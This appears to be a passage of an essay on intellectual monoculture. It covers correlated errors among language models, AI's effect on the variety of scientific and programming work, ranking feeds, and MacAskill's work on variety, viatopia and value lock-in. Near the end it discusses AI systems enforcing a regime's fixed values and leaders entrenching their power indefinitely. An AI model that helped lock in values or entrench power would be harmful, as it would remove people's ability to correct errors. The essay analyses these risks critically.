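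Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. That was about two and a half times as many shared failures as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared failures.

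Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Better models also make fewer mistakes, which can offset the overlap. For example, if two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently of each other, both are wrong on 4%. If they are replaced by two better models that are each wrong on only 5% but always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 5%. People who consult both models would then get a wrong answer from both about as often as before, but they could no longer notice mistakes by comparing the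 answers.

Models share only some of their errors, however. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues combined forecasts from pairs of weaker models. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one such pair matched or beat the strongest single model. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so luck may have helped some of them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which models improved their forecasts by deliberating with different models, but not with copies of themselves.

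### How much agreement is too much?

All these comparisons depend on how often models would agree if they were independent. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each scores 60%. A researcher who knows only these scores would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). This happens on 70% of them, even if one model's success on a given question doesn't make the other's more likely. She could mistake the difference for evidence that the models work in similar ways.

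*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two datasets from earlier research on correlated errors, accounting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs that had seemed very similar agreed slightly less than expected.

But they had to infer which questions were difficult from the models' own errors. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, this method will treat the questions it affects as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared once they added other companies' models, which got some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no single number can establish how much monoculture exists.

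When two models both get a question wrong, asking the second for another opinion does not help, whether the question is hard or the models share a blind spot. The cause matters in deciding whom to ask next, because a person or a differently designed system may be able to correct a shared blind spot, while everyone may get a hard question wrong.

### Have people picked up the models' mistakes?

Spiro also tested whether AI had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that his three models later gave. They also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when more information arrives. After allowing for this, he found no significant influence from the models.

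This test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence. The second forecast could also date from as early as February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of his three models existed yet. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site takes the median of their forecasts, which a few people copying an AI would hardly move.

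The survey of forecasting agents describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. Forecasts can become more accurate while their remaining errors become more alike, but the survey does not report whether this happened.

### Similar words and similar ideas

The clearest changes are in wording. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common words through 2.5 million scientific papers. Use of 796 of them, including "underscore" and "establish", rose sharply after 2022, while 199 plainer words, such as "good" and "happen", declined. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell steeply. Scientists can adopt the same wording and still report original findings.

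Ideas can converge too. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories higher on average than stories written without help, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike.

Expression is easier to separate from ideas in computer code, because two programs can use different names and still solve a problem in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce steps that involve chance. The number 42 was already a popular choice because of a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams, but its popularity grew about three times as fast after ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, about 92% of programs with a seed used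 42.

Burtch then compared the programs in each contest by two measures, one of their literal text and one of what they were meant to do. After 2022 the text became more alike, especially in variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data, but the approaches did not. The same pattern appeared among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of new contestants does not explain it. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were slightly more alike by one of his two measures, but this link was much weaker than the link with text.

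His explanation is that contestants told the AI which method they wanted and left the details to it. This seems plausible, and it implies that methods could also converge if people start letting the AI choose them. Kaggle contestants also have a strong incentive to find something their rivals have missed. An office worker who needs an acceptable report by Friday has much less reason to reject the AI's first suggestion.

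A model's output can narrow even if its users' ideas do not. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured how often language models mention different solutions to climate change, before and after the later stages of training that make them useful as assistants. They report that models specialised in a subject can help preserve a broader range of perspectives. They gave every model nearly the same question, so their measurements don't show how varied the answers are when many people ask different questions in their own words.

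### What scientists choose to study

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mapped 41.3 million natural science papers by topic. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this map than batches of other papers, and tended to cluster where data were plentiful. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had little personal reason to avoid the crowded topics. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics.

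These studies compare AI-based papers with other papers, so they don't show how broad science would have been without AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' collection, so they could all concentrate on a few topics while science as a whole stayed as broad as before. Most of the period that study covers also came before large language models.

Studies of the years since ChatGPT appeared have found less narrowing, and sometimes the opposite. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed between 2015 and 2025. In computer science it declined steadily, but the decline began long before 2022, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning. Papers in medicine and biology seemed to become more alike much faster after 2022, but most of this apparent loss of variety disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases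 about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and more than expected from the earlier trend. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing explored new fields more than others, but they had already done so before ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change.

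Scientists who use language models also seem to read more widely. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), they cite more books and more recent, less-cited work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports references to a broader range of topics, but warns that a citation can be superficial. An author can cite a paper without reading it or learning from it.

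AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, widened the range of topics in its field. In 2021 its developers released hundreds of thousands of predictions almost at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Researchers who all rely on AlphaFold could still share its mistakes, even if they study very different proteins. But laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, which gives scientists an independent way to check the predictions.

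More topics do not necessarily mean more views on each topic. If a thousand scientists each studied a different question, each might have no colleague who could challenge the answer. To measure the variety that matters most for correcting mistakes, researchers would have to compare the methods and conclusions of scientists who work on the same question.

### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Language models serve many purposes, but the programs that rank social media posts have often optimised for one measurable goal, engagement, which includes how likely a user is to like, share or reply to a post. In early 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking program by asking hundreds of users about the posts it selected for them and about the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the program selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of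 the latest posts. Users did not prefer the political posts the program selected, and said its selections made them feel worse about their political opponents.

If Twitter wanted satisfied users, it was optimising for the wrong goal, which Milli and colleagues found by asking users what they wanted. When they re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the selected posts were less angry but also seemed more likely to agree with users' existing political views. Ranking posts this way could therefore have reduced users' contact with people who might tell them they were wrong.

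A platform's staff can also add a second goal by hand. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video feed where staff slightly raised the scores of sleep-reminder clips late at night so that the clips could displace other videos. Someone had to decide that sleep mattered, but the ranking program did not need a new measure of sleep.

Evidence that such feeds change people's beliefs is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments and observational studies both for and against the claim that recommendation programs create echo chambers. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political views did not become significantly more or less polarised. Their friends still used the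 usual feeds and wrote posts for those feeds, so the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone switched.

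## Choosing one measure of value for the long-term future

Nobody can test by experiment what happens when a whole civilisation adopts one measure of value and keeps it for thousands of years, so the case for or against doing this rests on argument. The main danger is that the measure is wrong, and the civilisation might then become extremely good at producing the wrong thing.

### Experiments in living and small steps

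In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people differ too much in temperament and abilities for anyone to know in advance which way of life will suit each of them. He wanted society to permit "experiments in living", provided they did not harm others, so that people could see how each turned out. He defended free speech on similar grounds, arguing that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite.

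In Hayek's account, competing firms mostly discover better ways of supplying what customers want, whereas Mill thought people could also discover better things to want. A girl who grows up believing that marriage is the only good life for a woman may change her mind after watching her unmarried aunt run a school.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. If people also learn over time what is worth having, a detailed plan for the distant future will leave out whatever they have yet to learn.

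Popper's second argument favours reform in small steps. If a city changes one rule at its clinics and more patients die, officials know where to look, but if it changes ten at once, the fault could lie with any one rule or any combination of them, 1,023 possibilities in all. Popper also thought that planners who remake a whole society have to silence complaints, because too many people have reasons to object.

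Small steps help most when results appear quickly and everyone agrees on what counts as a bad result. They would not have helped the German foresters much, since a single change took a century to show its effects. Reformers who undo every step that makes things worse can also miss a much better arrangement that requires several changes together.

### How two mild principles favour a world of copies

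Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft in this field by William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, who developed its central idea with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill asks readers to compare two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very different lives, all of them very good. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

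MacAskill finds it intuitive that Variety is better, but two principles that almost all prominent theories accept imply the opposite. Under *Pareto*, if two worlds contain the same people, the first is better when at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

Suppose that Variety contains only a painter with a wellbeing of 10, a sailor with 9 and a gardener with 8.

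1. Raise the sailor and the gardener to 10, leaving them a sailor and a gardener. By Pareto, this world is better than Variety.
2. Replace them with two copies of the painter. There are still three people at 10, so by Anonymity this world is exactly as good as the one in step 1.
3. Three identical painters are therefore better than the painter, the sailor and the gardener of Variety.

Neither principle depends on whether people's lives differ. MacAskill concludes that a theory that ranks worlds only by levels of wellbeing must either rank the world of copies higher or treat the two worlds as incomparable. He thinks the problem could become practical if people learn to create digital minds and copy them perfectly. Under most theories, the best use of fixed resources would then be to find the kind of life that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, and create only lives of that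 kind.

One possible reply is that the copies would not be so well off. A reader commenting on MacAskill's follow-up, also titled *The Saturation View*, suggests that a good life may require relationships with people unlike oneself. Even then, a civilisation could copy a whole community instead of a single person, but the reader finds this prospect much less disturbing.

### Making variety part of the measure

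MacAskill's remedy is to make variety part of what the formula counts. He imagines a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. A good experience adds wellbeing at its own place on the map and at places nearby. The more wellbeing a place already has, the less value each further unit adds, and the value of each place has a ceiling. In his simplified version, a place with *x* units of wellbeing contributes

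value = *x* / (*x* + 1)

Suppose a society can produce either nine units of one kind of experience, or three units each of two kinds too different to affect each other's value. The first option is worth 9/10 = 0.9. The second is worth 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, although it contains a third less wellbeing. In the version MacAskill prefers, value levels off much more slowly. Two identical blissful lives are worth almost twice as much as one, and the formula hardly differs from adding up wellbeing until there are enormous numbers of similar experiences.

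The ceilings also limit how much a society should gamble. If value is simply total wellbeing, a tiny chance of a large enough population can outweigh any guaranteed good future. But if the best conceivable world is worth 1 and a guaranteed future is worth 0.6, a gamble with a 1% chance of success that otherwise yields nothing is worth at most 0.01. A society that followed this formula would have less reason to stake everything on one extreme plan.

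#### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill accepts that variety is useful for learning and as a hedge when nobody is sure what has value. He thinks variety would still be good without these benefits. Suppose the universe repeats one moment almost endlessly, and some wonderful moment of falling in love never happens because it scores very slightly lower. He feels that such a universe has lost something.

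He also argues that most people would not spend an extremely long life reliving their best moment, even if they could never get bored. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, variety should matter across lives as well as within one. He adds that the first *David* seems to have had more value than any replica of it.

The argument about a single life is the most persuasive, because it may convince people who do not share MacAskill's reaction to Homogeneity. But a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives all the lives in Variety. MacAskill answers that, morally speaking, perhaps everyone is living one shared life. Many people will find this harder to believe than the conclusion it supports.

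He also thinks the view is more plausible because it avoids the "repugnant conclusion" that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of wonderful ones. To get this result, he assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map. He has independent reasons for this assumption, for example that a flash of creative insight cannot be only barely good. But he also defends the assumption by pointing out that it avoids the repugnant conclusion, so avoiding that conclusion is weaker evidence for the view than it first appears.

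#### Who benefits?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replied that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world. Anyone who thinks art or wild nature has value beyond what people get from it already accepts a claim of that kind.

*The Reified Referent* supports Thornley's point with a story about two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal. All these experiences are equally pleasant. The Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher, although neither person would gain by switching to it. According to the post, only an imaginary observer looking into both rooms could care about the difference.

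One reply, which the post describes as puzzling, is that nobody experiences the total of everyone's wellbeing either. The post answers that a total at least counts only things that someone feels. This difference is real, but it settles the dispute only for people who already believe that only what someone feels can matter.

Suffering is a more serious problem, and MacAskill calls it the strongest argument against his view. If repeated suffering also matters less and less, 99 units of one kind count as 0.99 against a world, and 199 units count as 0.995. Inflicting another 100 units then lowers the world's value by only 0.005. A tiny pleasure of a completely new kind, with 0.01 units of wellbeing, adds about 0.0099, so under the formula the two changes together are an improvement.

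He could let suffering count without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He points out that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get faces a similar problem if it tells people to maximise expected value. Letting value level off more slowly would make such cases rare, but would not remove them.

### Discovering what is worth having

*Optimization and its Discontents*, published by the Cosmos Institute in May 2026, argues that MacAskill has misunderstood why variety matters. It follows Mill and the Prussian educator Wilhelm von Humboldt in holding that people develop by meeting others who live differently, and find out what is worth caring about by living. On this view, knowledge of what is valuable is scattered among many people, like the knowledge of prices and places that Hayek described, and much of it does not exist yet. A theorist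 who draws a map of all valuable experiences would therefore repeat the central planner's mistake. MacAskill admits that he chose the structure of his map to "generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse).

This criticism is right about the map, which has to include experiences that nobody has had. If the map leaves out something valuable, filling in the rest will not reveal the gap. The formula gives variety a higher value, but it is still a single measure. A society could fill the map with trillions of kinds of pleasure without anyone ever questioning the map. The problem with suffering shows that this would be dangerous, because people can tell that the formula's answer is wrong only by using moral judgement that the formula omits.

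The comparison with Popper's targets is less fair. Popper argued that nobody can predict history, but MacAskill ranks possible futures without predicting which will happen. Anyone can judge that a future full of torture would be worse than one without it. MacAskill also published his view as a draft, told readers that he was not asking them to accept it outright, and answered their objections. A formula that is open to criticism contributes to moral debate, which is how the Cosmos Institute wants people to settle such questions.

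The institute also ranks futures, since it says that some are "(much) better than others". *Against Population Ethics* tries to avoid the difficulty by rejecting questions about which of two populations is better. But people whose choices affect who will exist still have to choose, and refusing to compare the results gives them no guidance.

#### When has an experiment in living failed?

If people discover values through experiments in living, they need a way to tell when an experiment has failed, and the institute does not supply one. Mill gave part of an answer in *Utilitarianism*, where he proposed trusting the preferences of people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. People leaving is another sign of failure. If half the members of a commune go home within five years and nobody wants to return, it has probably failed them.

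Neither test is reliable by itself. Members who stay may have nowhere else to go, or may have learned to want very little. Someone who has tried two ways of life may prefer the first only because she grew up with it. Both tests also leave out harm to outsiders, which Mill dealt with separately by denying that people were free to harm others.

The tests would fail completely in Homogeneity, because every copy could sincerely report that it was content and none would have lived any other way. This supports the institute's view that variety matters as a means, because people can judge a way of life properly only if some of them have known another.

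The two accounts of variety also favour different societies. A thousand sealed colonies, each enjoying a different pleasure, would cover much of MacAskill's map but could learn nothing from one another. Ten neighbouring towns whose residents had similar pleasures but different schools, laws and religions would cover much less of it, but they would be better for correcting errors of goal because residents could compare the towns and move between them. If a society somehow knew for certain that it had found the best life, MacAskill's argument would still give it a reason to keep others, but the institute's would not.

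MacAskill offers a reason to protect variety that would apply even then. If everyone separately looks for the best life, they may all choose the same one, even if they would all prefer a varied world. Variety would be a public good, like clean air, that people could secure only by coordinating. This resembles the case of the clinics that all copy the highest scorer, except that here each person may have chosen well for herself.

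### Convergence and compromise

Choosing the wrong values would be less worrying if people could expect to agree eventually on the right ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against relying on this. People now widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. One person might want a life of pure bliss and another a life in which she gets what she wants. The more power each has to pursue this, the less their ideal lives will resemble each other, which is similar to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

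More reflection may not make people's moral views more alike either. People who start with similar views could move further apart the longer they reflect, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after each walks ten metres but could be 200 miles apart after each walks a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, people might learn them and still not want to act on them. If there are none, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach exactly the same view.

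Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people's values will converge in the future. People today naturally approve of the process that gave them their own values. Many oppressed groups also won their rights by protesting, but chickens cannot protest, and a company could design digital workers that never complain. In such cases, the people making the mistake will not hear about it from those it harms, so others have to look for it.

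Compromise may achieve more than agreement. Suppose most people want a comfortable civilisation in our galaxy, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the other galaxies, both can have nearly everything they want. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might also share a "hybrid" good, such as creating people who are both blissful and wise.

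Such a bargain would preserve different ways of life without anyone having to prove which was best. But it works poorly when two groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. One group could also extort concessions by threatening to create things that another finds terrible, and a majority might ban what the minority values most.

### Keeping options open

MacAskill proposes postponing the choice of a final goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a "viatopia" as a society that is on course for a near-best future without knowing what that future will be. He compares such a society to a teenager who has not chosen a career but knows that a good education will keep many open. It would have a low risk of catastrophe, many possible futures still available, and institutions that helped better arguments win. He thinks Popper's piecemeal approach is insufficient for the arrival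 of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because people will face many huge problems at once and need some way to decide which come first.

Moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral view is correct, gives a society a reason to wait before committing to one view. Suppose a society is 60% confident in its favourite view, and that acting on the correct view would produce a future worth 100, while acting on a wrong one would produce a future worth 10. Committing now is worth 64 on average (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10). If waiting reduces the value of the future by a tenth but raises the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, it is worth about 82. If waiting raises that chance to only 65%, it is worth about 62, and the society should commit now.

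These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for waiting depends on people learning something while they wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence therefore weaken that case somewhat. But a society can improve its choice without full agreement, for example by discovering which beings can suffer.

#### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year, so delaying a technology that would prevent 1% of those deaths would result in about 600,000 more deaths for each year of delay. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement of space, because the way people first divide its resources could shape the future for a very long time. That delay seems much less harmful, since few people alive today would lose anything they urgently need.

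Waiting can also cause conflict. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) favours agreements that expire on a fixed date, but notes that countries might spend huge amounts competing for influence before each renewal. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* warns that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one that superintelligent AI might later help people write.

Somebody also has to enforce the wait. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power could also decide to stop change permanently. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on a world government, but a weaker objection to a plan that divides power among several countries.

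Finally, a society that kept every option open would have to tolerate plainly bad practices. It would have been wrong, for example, to preserve slavery in a few provinces in case it later proved valuable. But a society can ban a practice without banning discussion of it. If a country abolishes slavery, keeps full records of what it was like and lets people argue about the law, it gives up very little that it could need to correct a mistake. Mill's rule against harming others also justifies the ban. Factory farming is harder, because people disagree about how much harm to animals counts, and waiting for them to agree means letting the harm continue.

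### How an error of goal could become permanent

Waiting would matter less if every society could reverse its choices later. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why societies may lose this ability. In it, MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, in which values are locked in when powerful people or groups who could once have adopted many different values now hold a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt others. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a false belief might spread in this way as people and an AI convince each other of it. MacAskill is more concerned with rulers who lock in values on purpose.

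In the past, rulers died, and their successors often disagreed with them. China's household farming, for example, spread across the country only after Mao's death. If rulers could live indefinitely, or leave power to digital copies of themselves, people could no longer count on a successor with different views. A regime could also design new digital citizens to approve of it, so it would not need to suppress dissent.

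A government might write its values into a constitution and have a very capable AI enforce it. The government could store copies of the original AI in many places and use them to check that later versions still had the same aims. Such a system could be excellent at correcting errors in its methods and in how it carried them out. But it would treat any departure from the original values as a fault to repair, including a change made because those values had turned out to be wrong.

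Leaders could start with temporary control and extend it. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Suppose they have a 90% chance of keeping power through each period. Ten periods of doubling length last 10,230 years, and the leaders have about a 35% chance of keeping power through them all. If they had to secure power again every ten years, they would need to succeed 1,023 times in a row, and their chance would be practically zero. The difference depends entirely on assuming that a long period is no riskier than a short one. That has not been true of past governments, but it might become true if AI could predict most threats and there were no rival countries left.

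Rivals also matter because people inside a country can compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. Under a single world regime, they would have nobody to compare themselves with and nowhere to move. MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have such lasting effects. This is a judgement about technologies that do not yet exist, so it deserves much less confidence than the historical point that rulers usually try to keep power when they can.

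Some lock-in could be desirable. A society that makes none of its rules permanent may later lose its freedom to a dictator, and even a viatopia would need institutions that nobody could easily overturn. MacAskill suggests that a flawed moral view is more likely to persist than a flawed method of forming moral views, which may eventually correct itself. This is a reason to entrench the right to dissent rather than a particular account of the good life. Even that right could have the wrong limits, for example by giving no voice to beings who can suffer but cannot speak, though people would remain free to object.
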